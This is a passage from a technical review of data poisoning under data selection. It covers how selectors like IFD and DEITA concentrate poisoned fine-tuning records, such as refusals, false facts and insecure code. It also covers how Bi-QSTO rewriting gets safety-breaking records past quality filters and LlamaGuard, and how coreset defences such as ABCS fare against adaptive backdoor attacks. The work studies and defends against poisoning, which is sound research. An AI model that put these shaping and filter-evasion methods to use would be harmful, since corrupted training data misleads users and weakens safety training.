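DEITA slightly diluted the refusals but selected every insecure-code record. IFD concentrated the refusals and selected no insecure code. LESS also concentrated the refusals, but it removed nearly all the false facts. A developer who tested a selector against one harm could therefore misjudge its safety. The researchers' defence requires two dissimilar selectors to agree.

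The scoring rules may explain the split on refusals. A refusal to answer a harmless question is unexpected, which would tend to raise its IFD score, but also unhelpful, which would tend to lower its DEITA score. The paper does not test this explanation.

The zero for IFD on insecure code calls for some caution because IFD and DEITA ranked the same 93 records, which the supplier may have shaped with DEITA's scores. If so, the zero would mean that the shaping transferred badly from DEITA to IFD. A supplier who shaped insecure code for IFD might do better.

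Ren and colleagues measured the effect of shaping only for refusals. With IFD, choosing the best version of each record raised E from 1.21 to 6.07. With LESS, E was 1.85 for an existing attack that ignores the selector and 5.18 for the shaped poison. With DEITA, shaping more than tripled E, from 0.27 to 0.93, but the poison was still slightly diluted. The researchers did not test unshaped versions of the false facts or the insecure code. DEITA might have ranked the insecure code highly without shaping, for instance because programming tasks look complex next to everyday instructions.

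### How the models behaved

After training on the records that IFD selected, Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of harmless test requests, compared with 0% for a model trained without poison. By the formula, an E of 6.07 with a 15% budget means that about 91% of the poison was selected. With 9% to 10% of the pool poisoned, refusals would have made up 55% to 61% of the training set, which explains the large effect.

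For DEITA, an E of 0.93 would have left refusals at roughly 9% of the training set, yet the model refused only 1% of requests. At least for this harm, a moderate amount of poison had very little effect.

Models can also behave quite differently at similar enrichment factors (E). In a test that appears to use LESS, E was 5.18, but the refusal rate reached only 19%. Replacing the selector with random choice lowered E for the same poison to 1.11 and the refusal rate to 1%.

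The insecure-code attack worked on Qwen3-32B in all three training runs. The poisoned models wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 tests, while the clean models never did. These models had trained on an earlier version of the pool, before the researchers narrowed the test to three weaknesses and recounted the selected records, so the count of 93 poisoned records among 223 does not exactly match their training data.

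General ability hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who monitored only capability scores would have missed both attacks. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a standard capability test fell from 73.2 to 73.0 after the refusal attack. The insecure-code attack lowered a programming score by 0.4 points on average, less than the variation between runs.

### Budget, poisoning rate and scoring model

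For the three vulnerable pairs that Ren and colleagues tested, E fell as the budget rose from 10% to 40% of the pool. But a larger budget does not remove poison from a fixed ranking. DEITA selected all 93 insecure-code records with a 15% budget, so doubling the budget would add only clean records. This would halve E to 3.33 but leave all 93 insecure-code records in the training set.

Below 10%, the trend sometimes reversed slightly. E falls when the next records selected contain a smaller share of poison than those already chosen. Near the top of a ranking, a few clean records can come before a run of poisoned ones, and E then rises as the selector adds the poisoned records.

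The test of poisoning rates used false facts, IFD and a 5% budget. The table adds the survival rate and the poisoned share of the selected set, both calculated from the formula.

| Poisoned share of pool | E | Survival rate | Poisoned share of selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.04 | 35% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.78 | 54% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 12.81 | 64% | 6% |

E rises as poison becomes rarer because poisoned records compete with each other for selection. When they make up 10% of the pool, there are enough of them to fill the budget twice. At 1%, they compete mostly with clean records, so each one is more likely to be selected.

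Ren and colleagues conclude that the attacker need not supply much of the pool. The figures support this for selection, but they trained no models in this test. The poisoned share of the selected set fell from 70% to 11%, and the refusal result for DEITA suggests that a share of around 10% may have little effect. A simple backdoor might be more dangerous at these rates, because its success depends mainly on the number of poisoned records.

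A larger scoring model made the attack stronger. As the model that calculated the IFD scores grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, E for the same pool of false facts rose from 2.84 to 5.12 to 7.04. The supplier did not need a copy of the same size, since poison prepared with the 8-billion-parameter model still had an E of 7.07 when the 32-billion-parameter model scored it. Both results come from one random seed, one selector and one harm, again without any training.

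### Two hundred random records against two hundred selected ones

A selector could make poison more harmful by choosing more of it or by choosing the most damaging records. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues built two training sets of 825 records each. Both contained the same 625 clean records, plus 200 from a pool of 500 records containing false facts. The researchers used IFD to select the 200 for one set and drew the 200 for the other at random.

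Both poisoned sets lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 36.2% after clean training to 30.7%. When the model wrote its own answers, the share of true answers fell from 67.9% to 63.1% with the random set and to 64.1% with the selected set.

These results suggest that IFD did harm by admitting many poisoned records, since the ones it chose were no more damaging than a random draw. Random selection of 825 records from the pool of 5,500 would have admitted about 75 poisoned records, while IFD admitted 200. The control keeps the number of poisoned records equal, so it leaves out the main thing a selector changes. Each set had only one training run, so the test could easily have missed a small difference in how damaging the records were.

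Another comparison suggests that the share of poisoned records in the training set matters for false facts. When the model trained on the full pool, which contained 500 poisoned records (9%), its multiple-choice score fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points over three runs, which was not statistically significant. When it trained on the records IFD selected, the average fall was 6.2 points, although only 200 of those records (24%) were poisoned.

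Souly and colleagues found nearly the opposite for backdoors, whose success depended much more on the number of poisoned records than on their share. The two findings may be compatible. Clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to counteract the backdoor, whereas ordinary truthful answers could well counteract false ones. But the full-pool runs also involved far more training on clean data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the share.

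### Poison that passes a quality filter

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, studied fine-tuning that makes a safety-trained model answer dangerous requests. Their pool had 100 poisoned records and 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public collection of instructions with human-written answers. The selector, a small language model called DataMan that rates text quality, discarded between 0% and 90% of the pool. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on what remained and asked each one 330 harmful questions. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

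Their method, Bi-QSTO, uses a language model to rewrite seed records repeatedly so that they earn high quality ratings but keep their harmful effect on training. They compared the rewritten records with overtly harmful ones and with ordinary Dolly records that happen to weaken safety training. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) introduced Bi-Anchor, one way of finding such ordinary records. In that paper, fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless-looking records from Alpaca raised the success rate of harmful requests to 71%, compared with 13% for a random subset.

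The table shows the results after DataMan had discarded 90% of the pool.

| Poison | Survival rate | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Overtly harmful | 0% | 1.87 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Bi-Anchor | 32% | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Bi-QSTO, harmless seeds | 83–85% | 2.20 | 2.36 | 1.63 |
| Bi-QSTO, harmful seeds | 91–92% | 3.30 | 4.01 | 3.43 |

Without filtering, the overtly harmful records did the most damage, with scores of 4.36 to 4.64. DataMan removed 70% of them when it discarded 10% of the pool, and all of them when it discarded 90%. But 91 or 92 of the 100 strongest rewritten records survived the 90% cut. They made up about 46% of the 200 remaining records, which gives an E of about 9.1 out of a maximum of 10.

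Filtering widened the gap between poisoned and clean fine-tuning. Without filtering, poison raised Llama2's score only from 2.25 to 2.55, because fine-tuning on clean Dolly data already weakened the models' safety. After 90% filtering, poison raised the score from 1.65 to 3.30. The gap grew on the other two models as well. Filtering raised the poisoned share from 5% to 46%, but it also cut the training set to a tenth of its size, which left less clean data to weaken the models' safety.

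Surviving selection was not enough for the attack to succeed. At least 83 of the 100 records rewritten from harmless seeds survived, but they raised the score only moderately on two models and not at all on Qwen2. The results for Bi-Anchor were the reverse of those for the overtly harmful data. Its records survived at about three times the average rate, even though nobody had rewritten them to be selected, but they had little effect in the filtered training sets.

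### How firm the survival figures are

The 91% survival rate may depend partly on how the software breaks ties. Of the strongest rewritten records for Llama2, 91% received a 5, DataMan's highest overall rating. Survival rates for several kinds of poison also stayed exactly the same as filtering rose from 30% to 70%, which suggests that many records shared a rating. If more clean records scored 5 than the budget could hold, the amount of poison that survived would have depended on the order of tied records. Breaking ties at random could then have produced a lower survival rate.

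The finding that selection removes overtly harmful data may not generalise either. Li and colleagues also tested several selectors on two other harmful collections, and some harmful records survived even heavy filtering. On one collection, the difficulty-based selector Superfiltering sometimes raised the harmful share of the data because it removed clean records faster than harmful ones.

The harmfulness scores depend somewhat on the model that rates the answers. Five rating models gave the same 330 answers average scores between 3.17 and 3.58, and GPT-4o-mini gave the highest. This difference is too small to explain the gap between 3.30 and 1.65, but the absolute scores could be a few tenths lower with another rater.

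A safety filter would not reliably catch the rewritten records either. LlamaGuard, a model that classifies unsafe text, flagged 87 of the 100 overtly harmful records, but only 7 of the 100 rewritten from harmful seeds and none of those rewritten from harmless seeds.

### Transfer to other models and selectors

Poison that Li and colleagues prepared using Llama2-7B also worked on other models. After 90% filtering, it produced scores of 4.05 on Llama3-8B, 2.85 on Qwen2-7B, 3.92 on Llama2-13B and 2.93 on Llama2-70B. The attacker therefore did not need to know which of these models the developer would fine-tune.

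The researchers then ran the same poisoned records through two other selectors, QuRater and DEITA, without adapting the records to either. More of them survived than overtly harmful or ordinary records did, and they still damaged the models' safety after 90% filtering. The attacker therefore has less need to know the exact selector, as long as the developer uses one that rewards similar qualities in a text.

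A further test showed that the attack depended little on DataMan's precise scores. When the researchers left out the stage that optimises for quality, 88% of the rewritten records still scored 4 or 5. Llama2's harmfulness score after 90% filtering was 3.21, compared with 3.30 for the full method. Fluent rewriting seems to have been nearly enough to pass the filter.

Li and colleagues also give a simple mathematical reason why a quality cutoff cannot remove all such poison. Suppose an attacker turns clean records into poisoned ones, and no record's quality score changes by more than δ. For any cutoff τ,

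Pr[poison scores at least τ] ≥ Pr[clean scores at least τ + δ].

If the attacker's change lowers a record's score by at most δ, any clean record that scores at least δ above the cutoff will still pass after the change. For example, if 10% of clean records score at least 4.5 and the change lowers scores by at most 0.5, at least 10% of the poisoned records will score 4 or more. This result depends on the assumption about δ and doesn't measure how much harm the selected records do.

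### DEITA and InsTag without their diversity rules

DEITA refers to both a score and a complete selector. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, designed the selector to account for diversity. It ranks the pool by complexity times quality, then works down the list and skips any record whose embedding is too close to that of one already chosen. The paper calls this measure a distance and keeps records below 0.9, but the rule makes sense only if the number is a similarity.

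Ren and colleagues describe DEITA as a quality-based selector that keeps the k highest-scoring examples, and they do not mention its diversity filter. Li and colleagues also treat it as a quality score. Other researchers distinguish between versions of DEITA. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025), for instance, tests DEITA's complexity score, its quality score and the full method with the filter as three separate selectors.

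Applying the missing filter could have greatly lowered E in the insecure-code test. If many of the 93 records resembled each other and the filter had kept only 30, E would have fallen from 6.67 to about 2.2. But a similarity limit of 0.9 removes only close copies, so a supplier could get around it by varying the tasks.

The filter could sometimes help an attacker. DEITA considers high-scoring records first, so a shaped record would usually enter before the clean records that resemble it, and the filter would then skip those clean records. Running DEITA with and without the filter on the same 1,488 records would show which effect is larger, and would require no new poison or training.

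In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to tag instructions by topic and purpose. Their selector sorts the records by number of tags and adds a record only if it has a tag that no chosen record has yet. When it reaches the end of the list, it clears the set of covered tags and repeats the process with the remaining records. They used it to choose 6,000 records from a pool of about 306,000.

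This rule would limit poison that shares the same tags. If 50 poisoned records all had the same five tags, the selector could add at most one of them in each pass. An attacker could try to give each record a new tag, but the tagging system discards any tag that appears fewer than 20 times in the data, so each new tag would need at least 20 records that carry it. Combining common tags in unusual ways might be easier, because a record with many tags comes early in the order and is likely to add something new.

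Ren and colleagues treat InsTag as a fixed ranking, which cannot incorporate this rule. They could have ranked records by their number of tags, although Lu and colleagues use this number to measure complexity. Ren and colleagues do not discuss a separate result for InsTag in their text. Across six selectors, including InsTag, higher enrichment went with a larger loss of truthfulness, with a rank correlation of −0.77 for multiple-choice questions and −0.89 for written answers.

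### When a record's chances depend on the others

The formula for E still works when a selector evaluates records jointly, because it depends only on which records the selector kept. In the earlier k-center example with a budget of 4, S_p is 1 and S_c is 1/997, so E is again 250.

What disappears is the fixed cutoff. QDIT, a selector from *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023), combines quality with facility location. In the notation of *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, it repeatedly adds the record x with the highest value of

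(1 − α) F(S ∪ {x}) + α q(x),

where F is the facility location objective, q(x) is a quality score and α sets the balance. Since F(S) is the same for every candidate, only the marginal gain affects the choice.

Suppose α is 0.5 and two similar poisoned records each have a quality score of 0.9. The first would add 0.5 to coverage, so its total is 0.70. Once it is in the set, the second would add only 0.05, so its total is 0.475. A clean record with a quality score of 0.6 and a coverage gain of 0.4 has a total of 0.50, so it is selected before the second poisoned record despite its lower quality score.

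A supplier facing such a selector would have to choose the versions of all its records together, because the best version of each might resemble the others. The diagnostic of Ren and colleagues and the inequality of Li and colleagues would no longer apply, because both compare individual scores with one cutoff.

The poisoning rate could also have a quite different effect under diversity selection, so the measured rise from 7.04 to 12.81 is weak evidence of what would happen there. If a joint selector keeps one record from each group of near-copies, raising the number of copies from 10 to 100 still leaves one record and cuts the survival rate from 10% to 1%. If the planted records are far apart, they might all survive at either poisoning rate.

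The results on budgets partly carry over. A larger budget still can't remove poison from a greedy selector's list, but E does not have to fall as the budget grows. In the facility location example, E rose from 0 with a budget of 2 to 200 with a budget of 5.

QuRater, DEITA and DataMan all score well-written text highly, which probably explains much of the poison's transfer between them. Poison shaped for quality may not transfer well to a distance-based selector, which does not favor good writing in itself. Rewriting many records in the same polished style might even bring their embeddings closer together, making k-center less likely to select them.

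The evidence about training probably applies more widely than the evidence about selection. In the test with 200 selected and 200 random records, the damage did not noticeably depend on how the poison had entered the training set. If a diversity selector chose 200 of the same records alongside the same clean data, a reasonable first guess is that the damage would be similar. But a diversity selector would also change the clean data and would probably choose a more varied 200. Backdoor experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues suggest that varied poison can be stronger.

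## Coreset selection as a defence against backdoors

Data selection can concentrate poisoned examples, but it might also be used to exclude them. Researchers have tried to build selectors that do this for image classifiers, using differences in how a model responds to poisoned and clean examples during training. They assume that the defender collects data from possibly malicious sources and has no examples known to be clean, and that the attacker can change the data but not the training process.

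### COLLIDER: choosing examples with central gradients

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022) proposed COLLIDER, which they describe as the first practical algorithm that uses coreset selection to train on backdoored data in a single run. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, it picks a fixed share of every class and trains only on that share. It compares examples by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's parameters. On a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10, the gradients of clean images lay close together, while those of poisoned images were scattered.

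The basic objective comes from earlier research on mislabelled data. It asks for the k examples that minimise

Σᵢ min { dᵢⱼ : j ∈ S },

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of examples i and j. If d₀ is a number at least as large as every distance, minimising this sum is the same as maximising

F(S) = Σᵢ max { d₀ − dᵢⱼ : j ∈ S }.

This objective is facility location with d₀ − dᵢⱼ as the similarity, so it is submodular and the greedy algorithm applies. COLLIDER therefore uses the same objective as many diversity selectors, but measures similarity with gradients instead of text or image embeddings.

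The difference between clean and poisoned gradients fades after the first few epochs, so the researchers added a second signal. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an example. In a plane, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so evenly spread points have an LID of 2. COLLIDER estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_q of an example's q nearest neighbours:

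LID = −[ (1/q) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_q) ]⁻¹

Neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. A high value means that even the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the others. The researchers expected this of poisoned images, because a trigger moves an image away from the clean ones. The full objective is

Σᵢ min { dᵢⱼ + λ LID(xⱼ) : j ∈ S },

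with λ = 0.01. Once the LID term is active, COLLIDER also permanently deletes the examples with the highest average LID, a few in each epoch.

The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by attack success. Poison made up 10% of the target class in the first three rows and 40% in the last. COLLIDER kept 40% of each class on SVHN and 30% on the other datasets.

| Data and trigger | No defence | Gradients only | COLLIDER |
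|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 92.2%, 100% | 84.9%, 74.9% | 80.7%, 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, patch with correct labels | 92.5%, 100% | 83.9%, 7.8% | 82.1%, 5.2% |
| SVHN, wave pattern | 95.8%, 77.4% | 92.3%, 24.3% | 89.7%, 6.2% |
| ImageNet-12, hidden patch | 91.4%, 49.4% | 87.3%, 37.6% | 85.2%, 19.1% |

COLLIDER blocked most of the attacks but lowered accuracy by up to 11.5 points. An older defence, Spectral Signatures, cut the first attack's success rate to 1.2% and kept accuracy at 92.1%, but it had no effect on the wave pattern. Spectral Signatures also trains the model twice, and COLLIDER took 22% less time on average. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later defences reduce accuracy much less.

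The gradient-only version was erratic, with a standard deviation of 35 points in attack success over five runs in the first row. The worked example suggests a reason besides the fading gradients, which is that a 30% budget leaves facility location plenty of room to select isolated examples. The LID penalty may do little to prevent this. As written, it counts once for each example that a chosen example represents, so an isolated example is penalised only once. The permanent deletions may therefore account for most of the improvement, but the main comparison introduces the deletions and the penalty together.

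Dolatabadi and colleagues report results only for attacks that predate COLLIDER, so none of them was designed to get around it.

### EPIC: deleting the isolated examples

EPIC, the coreset method compared with SAGE earlier, uses facility location's tendency to pick isolated examples. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) first train the model normally for a few epochs. EPIC then runs facility location on the gradients in each class and picks representatives equal to 10% to 30% of the data. It assigns every example to its nearest representative and deletes any representative with no other examples assigned to it. The model trains on the remaining data, and EPIC repeats the process every few epochs. COLLIDER, by contrast, trains only on the representatives.

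Most of the attacks in the paper try to make a model misclassify one particular image. The attacker slightly alters 500 training images so that their gradients approximate the gradient that would train the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers found that, in training from scratch, such an attack could work with only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images. The limit on visible changes prevents most images from getting close enough to the target gradient. The images that do get close come from different starting points, so their gradients differ from each other and from those of the rest of their class.

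This may explain an odd result in the *SAGE* paper, where EPIC removed only 60 of 500 poisoned images but the attack still mostly failed. If about 40 images were causing the backdoor, removing 60 that included them would be enough.

Against the strongest of these attacks on CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the success rate from 45% to 2.3% when representatives made up 10% of the data, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. When they made up 30%, the success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. When the developer trained only the final layer of an existing network, EPIC cut another attack's success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

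EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, the only backdoor attack in the main tests. The attack's success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%, and the model's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

The paper also proves that if deleting examples changes the total gradient by only a small amount, then under a technical condition on the loss, the training loss follows nearly the same course as it would on the full data. This limits the harm to ordinary learning, but not the amount of poison that survives.

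The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but Yang and colleagues discuss such an attacker without testing one. They say the attacker would have to make the effective poisoned images cluster together, so that none is alone. They expect this to take a lot of resources and perhaps weaken the attack, but they leave open whether a better choice of starting images would produce this clustering.

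### Why uncertainty can work as a filter

In July 2026, Zhao and Wressnegger presented Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS), which selects examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its gradients. A trigger is an easy shortcut to the answer, so a model usually learns it quickly, and its uncertainty on poisoned examples falls early in training. Selecting uncertain examples should therefore exclude the poisoned ones, unless the attacker has designed the poison to keep the model's uncertainty high, as ALA does.

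The attacker in this work can alter images and labels, and poisons 5% of the dataset in most tests. The defender wants a model that has no backdoor and is as accurate as one trained on clean data. The defence also shouldn't reduce accuracy if the dataset turns out to be clean. ABCS can discard doubtful examples because it only looks for a subset informative enough to train on, and doesn't try to recover every clean example.

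The researchers first compared existing criteria on CIFAR-10 under the Blend attack, using the same faint overlaid picture as in their k-center test. Entropy, margin and least confidence all gave accuracy close to that of clean training, and the poisoned share of the coreset was below 5%, so their enrichment factors were below 1. This was not enough to stop the backdoor reliably. A coreset of 20,000 images that was only 1% poisoned would still hold 200 poisoned images, ten times as many as DFCS needed for a 98% success rate.

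The loss-based criteria varied less between runs. Forgetting counts how often the model gets an example right and later gets it wrong, GraNd measures the size of an example's gradient, and EL2N measures the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Only EL2N, which adds up its scores over several epochs, kept the Blend attack's success rate between 2% and 6%. It failed against WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image.

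The appendix rejects three more criteria: k-center greedy; DeepFool, which picks images near the decision boundary; and Glister, which picks examples that improve performance on held-out data. The text cites unstable results, too much surviving poison, and lost accuracy as reasons for rejecting the group. It links k-center greedy's full coverage to surviving poison but doesn't otherwise specify which reasons apply to which criterion.

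The survey by Moser and colleagues lists subsets that change with the random seed as a typical failure of Glister. On clean CIFAR-10, Glister was also less accurate than random selection with a 10% budget (66.3% compared with 75.7%), but slightly more accurate with a 30% budget. It therefore seems likely to be unstable, and to reduce accuracy when the budget is small. Glister might also select poisoned examples if its held-out examples came from the same poisoned dataset, because learning the backdoor would then improve the score on those held-out examples.

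ABCS also drops the usual practice of selecting equal numbers of examples from each class, because that would guarantee a share of the coreset to the attacker's target class, which contains all the poisoned examples.

### Adding up entropy over training

A single measurement of uncertainty is unreliable because the gap between clean and poisoned examples closes as training goes on. Near the end, the model assigns high confidence to almost every example, so small random differences decide the ranking. Coresets containing 40% of the data, selected using the scores from one epoch, were occasionally almost free of poison but more often contained a lot of it.

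ABCS therefore averages each example's entropy over T epochs:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σₜ (Hₜ(x) − minₜ) / (maxₜ − minₜ)

Here Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for x in epoch t, and minₜ and maxₜ are the lowest and highest entropies of any example in that epoch. The normalisation scales each epoch's entropies to between 0 and 1, so epochs with high entropy don't dominate the average.

For example, suppose a hard clean image has uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 over four epochs, and a poisoned one has 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.06. The poisoned image is slightly more uncertain at the final epoch, but the clean image is much more uncertain on average (0.46 compared with 0.20).

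Averaging brought the poisoned share close to zero for entropy and margin but not for least confidence. Entropy also gave the best accuracy, so ABCS uses it.

ABCS begins with 10 warm-up epochs, which it also uses to set the selection budget. The budget is the number of examples whose entropy is above the average for correctly classified examples. On data poisoned with Blend, this rule kept 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of a set of traffic-sign photographs and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. Including misclassified examples in the average shrank the Tiny-ImageNet coreset to 49% of the dataset and reduced accuracy from 61% to 39%.

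In each of the next 40 epochs, ABCS trains the model on the whole dataset, then briefly retrains it with smoothed labels on the examples it predicts least confidently. With ten classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.19 and each of the others gets 0.09. This partly undoes what the model learned from those examples, so its predictions on hard clean examples stay uncertain while its predictions on most of the poisoned examples stay confident. ABCS then updates each example's running average. After the last epoch, it keeps the examples with the highest averages and trains a new model on them from scratch.

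### Accuracy and surviving poison

Across eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, the defence cut average attack success from nearly 100% to 1.8%, and average accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. Against the best of five earlier defences, attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on average, and at least one attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against each of the five.

The table shows five of the eight attacks. Each poisoned dataset had 2,500 poisoned images, and the number that survived selection is the reported coreset size multiplied by its poisoned share.

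| Attack | Poisoned share of coreset | Surviving poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small square) | 0.00% | 0 or 1 | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Blend (faint picture) | 0.00% | 0 or 1 | 94.6% | 0.8% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 0.20% | about 60 | 94.1% | 0.9% |
| LF (smooth pattern) | 0.19% | about 50 | 94.1% | 3.0% |
| A-Blend (pieces of a picture) | 0.54% | about 150 | 94.4% | 5.7% |

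Even for A-Blend, the enrichment factor was only 0.11 and the survival rate about 6%. WaNet and LF left similar numbers of poisoned images but had different success rates, so the count alone doesn't determine the success rate. Success rates of around 1% probably reflect ordinary misclassifications.

On clean CIFAR-10, a model trained with ABCS was as accurate as one trained normally, and on clean Tiny-ImageNet it was about one point less accurate. The whole process took about as long as normal training on CIFAR-10 and 25% longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

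The selected images also covered the clean data well. For 95% of the clean images, the nearest selected image was within a cosine distance of about 0.01, measured in the features of a model trained on clean data. A coreset can therefore have good coverage without including poison, at least when it keeps more than half of the data.

The main weakness is probably a low poisoning rate. A model learns a backdoor more slowly when it sees fewer poisoned examples, so the gap in entropy shrinks. At 1%, the lowest poisoning rate in the experiments, ABCS still kept attack success below 5%, but slightly more poison got through. DFCS succeeded on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate 25 times lower.

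### Attackers who know about ABCS

Unlike the other two papers, the ABCS paper tests attackers who know the selection rule. One attacker ranked the clean images by cumulative entropy and planted the trigger in the most uncertain 5%. The attack success rate after the defence rose from 5.7% to 11.7% for A-Blend, from 3.0% to 8.2% for LF and from 0.9% to 6.4% for WaNet. Another attacker began with half the dataset poisoned and repeatedly restored the images with the lowest scores, but the success rate stayed below 4%. Mixing four triggers in one dataset also failed, with a success rate of at most 2% for each.

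The most effective approach was to give some of the poisoned images random labels. The same trigger then appears with conflicting labels, so the model takes longer to learn it and remains less confident on the poisoned images. The table shows attack success first without a defence, then with ABCS.

| Attack | 10% random labels | 30% random labels | 50% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99%, 3% | 92%, 7% | 73%, 17% |
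| LF | 97%, 9% | 88%, 11% | 71%, 24% |
| IAB (a different trigger for each image) | 99%, 6% | 89%, 10% | 71%, 30% |

Zhao and Wressnegger emphasise that the attacker's backdoor becomes weaker on an undefended model. But an attacker who expects ABCS cares about the backdoor's success rate when ABCS is used. For IAB, random labels raised that rate from 1.2% to 30%, which could be enough for someone who can try the trigger many times.

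None of these attackers adjusted the images to keep entropy high. ALA does this for a model whose parameters the attacker has, but ABCS trains a new model and measures it over 40 epochs, and an attacker would find those measurements much harder to predict. An attacker could still run the same process on a copy of the dataset, so ABCS needs a test against poison optimised in this way.

ABCS is also untested against poison that isn't a backdoor. It relies on the model learning a trigger quickly, but the poisoned images that EPIC targets have no trigger, and the researchers found that these images were not consistently among the examples with the lowest confidence or the highest loss.

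### The assumption of clean data

Most coreset research has a different aim, which helps to explain why so many criteria fail on poisoned data. In their survey, Moser and colleagues give the standard definition, in which training examples come from the same distribution as future data and have their true labels. A good coreset stands in for the full dataset, so one that perfectly reproduced the effects of a backdoored dataset would reproduce the backdoor too. Moser and colleagues also note that in practice developers don't know in advance how many outliers or wrong labels their data contains.

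To illustrate the problem, the survey uses a version of CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the images have wrong labels. Accuracy dropped sharply for most methods at pruning ratios between 10% and 50%. The drop was largest for geometry-based methods such as k-center greedy, for GraNd, and for methods that match the gradient of the full dataset. One of the gradient-matching methods, CRAIG, uses facility location on gradients, much like the basic version of COLLIDER. Accuracy was more stable for Forgetting, for a submodular objective called GraphCut, and for CAL, which looks for similar examples with different predictions.

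A selection method that resists wrong labels may still fail against backdoors, because a randomly mislabelled image is hard to learn while an image with a trigger is easy. Forgetting was fairly stable with wrong labels but didn't reliably stop Blend. ABCS might have the opposite problem, because it keeps examples the model is unsure about, and many of those could be mislabelled. The random-label attack exploits this.

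### Would these defences work for language models?

Zhao and Wressnegger provide a little direct evidence from text. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of sentences. On a two-class dataset with ABCS, a trigger made of rare words succeeded 4.9% of the time, and the model's accuracy was 92.3%. A trigger based on sentence structure succeeded 12.7% of the time. With SEEP, a defence designed for text, the same two attacks succeeded 7.4% and 10.0% of the time.

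These results suggest that the method can work on words as well as images, but BERT was only classifying text into two labels. COLLIDER and EPIC also depend on labels, since they select within each class. A model that generates text predicts thousands of tokens in each record, and most of them may be ordinary even if the record is poisoned, so the trigger might be hard to detect from the model's average entropy over the record.

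Another obstacle is that ABCS tracks each example over dozens of epochs, while pretraining often uses a document only once or a few times. ABCS also trains on the entire pool before it selects anything, which is practical for a small classifier but not when the pool is too large to train on. A smaller model could do the scoring, but it might not learn the backdoor at the same speed as the larger one.

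Fine-tuning looks more suitable, because the pools are smaller and developers sometimes train on them more than once. But selecting uncertain examples can concentrate the poison there instead of removing it. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, IFD, which selects answers that a model finds hard to predict, concentrated refusals about sixfold. Such scores usually come from a model with little or no training on the pool, so a strange answer is still hard to predict. ABCS measures uncertainty while the model is learning the poison, when a repeated refusal might quickly become easy to predict. A developer could test this by scoring the same poisoned pool before and during fine-tuning.

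Rare poison would be harder to filter out. In the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 poisoned documents made up a share thousands of times smaller than the lowest poisoning rate in the ABCS experiments. Moser and colleagues note that most comparable evidence on coresets comes from image classification, and that in language-model pretraining the effect of selection is hard to separate from those of deduplication, quality filtering and the mix of sources.

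## Selection algorithms with robustness guarantees

The defences for image classifiers rest mainly on experiments. Researchers in optimisation have tried to prove that a selector still returns a good subset after a specific failure, such as the loss of some records. Like the ordinary greedy guarantee, their proofs usually concern the value of the objective and don't rule out poisoned records in the subset.

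### Choosing a subset by vote

Tran, Truong and Le (2025), in *RobustFSM*, consider parties who want to choose one shared subset without revealing their own data. Hospitals might do this to decide which scans to pay experts to label. Each party, or client, has a private submodular function fᵢ that measures how well a subset represents its data. Everyone knows the list of candidate records and the budget k. Federated submodular maximization is the problem of finding the subset with the highest average value across the n clients:

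max over S of (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(S), with |S| ≤ k.

The standard algorithm, FedCG, starts every candidate with a score of 0. In each round, the server sends the current scores to the clients, and each client votes for the k candidates that would raise its own function fastest. The server averages the votes and adds a small multiple of the average to the scores. At the end, it keeps the k candidates with the highest scores.

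The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and can make them send any votes. The attacker knows how the server and the honest clients work, but not the honest clients' private functions. The tests cover four attacks, called Random, Include, Exclude and Reverse. In Random, the dishonest clients vote at random. In Include, they promote the k lowest-ranked candidates, and in Exclude, they target the k highest-ranked ones.

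The Include attack is powerful because the dishonest clients agree. Suppose 20 of 60 clients lie and all vote for the same images. Any other image needs votes from 21 of the 40 honest clients to beat those images in that round. Honest clients hold different data and often prefer different images, so few images may get that many votes.

### How RobustFSM filters the votes

RobustFSM compares every pair of votes by counting the candidates on which they differ. The server then forms two groups, each containing two-thirds of the clients, so that the votes are as similar as possible in one group and as different as possible in the other. It averages the votes within each group and sends the two resulting versions of the scores to the clients. Each honest client continues from whichever version has the higher value under its own function.

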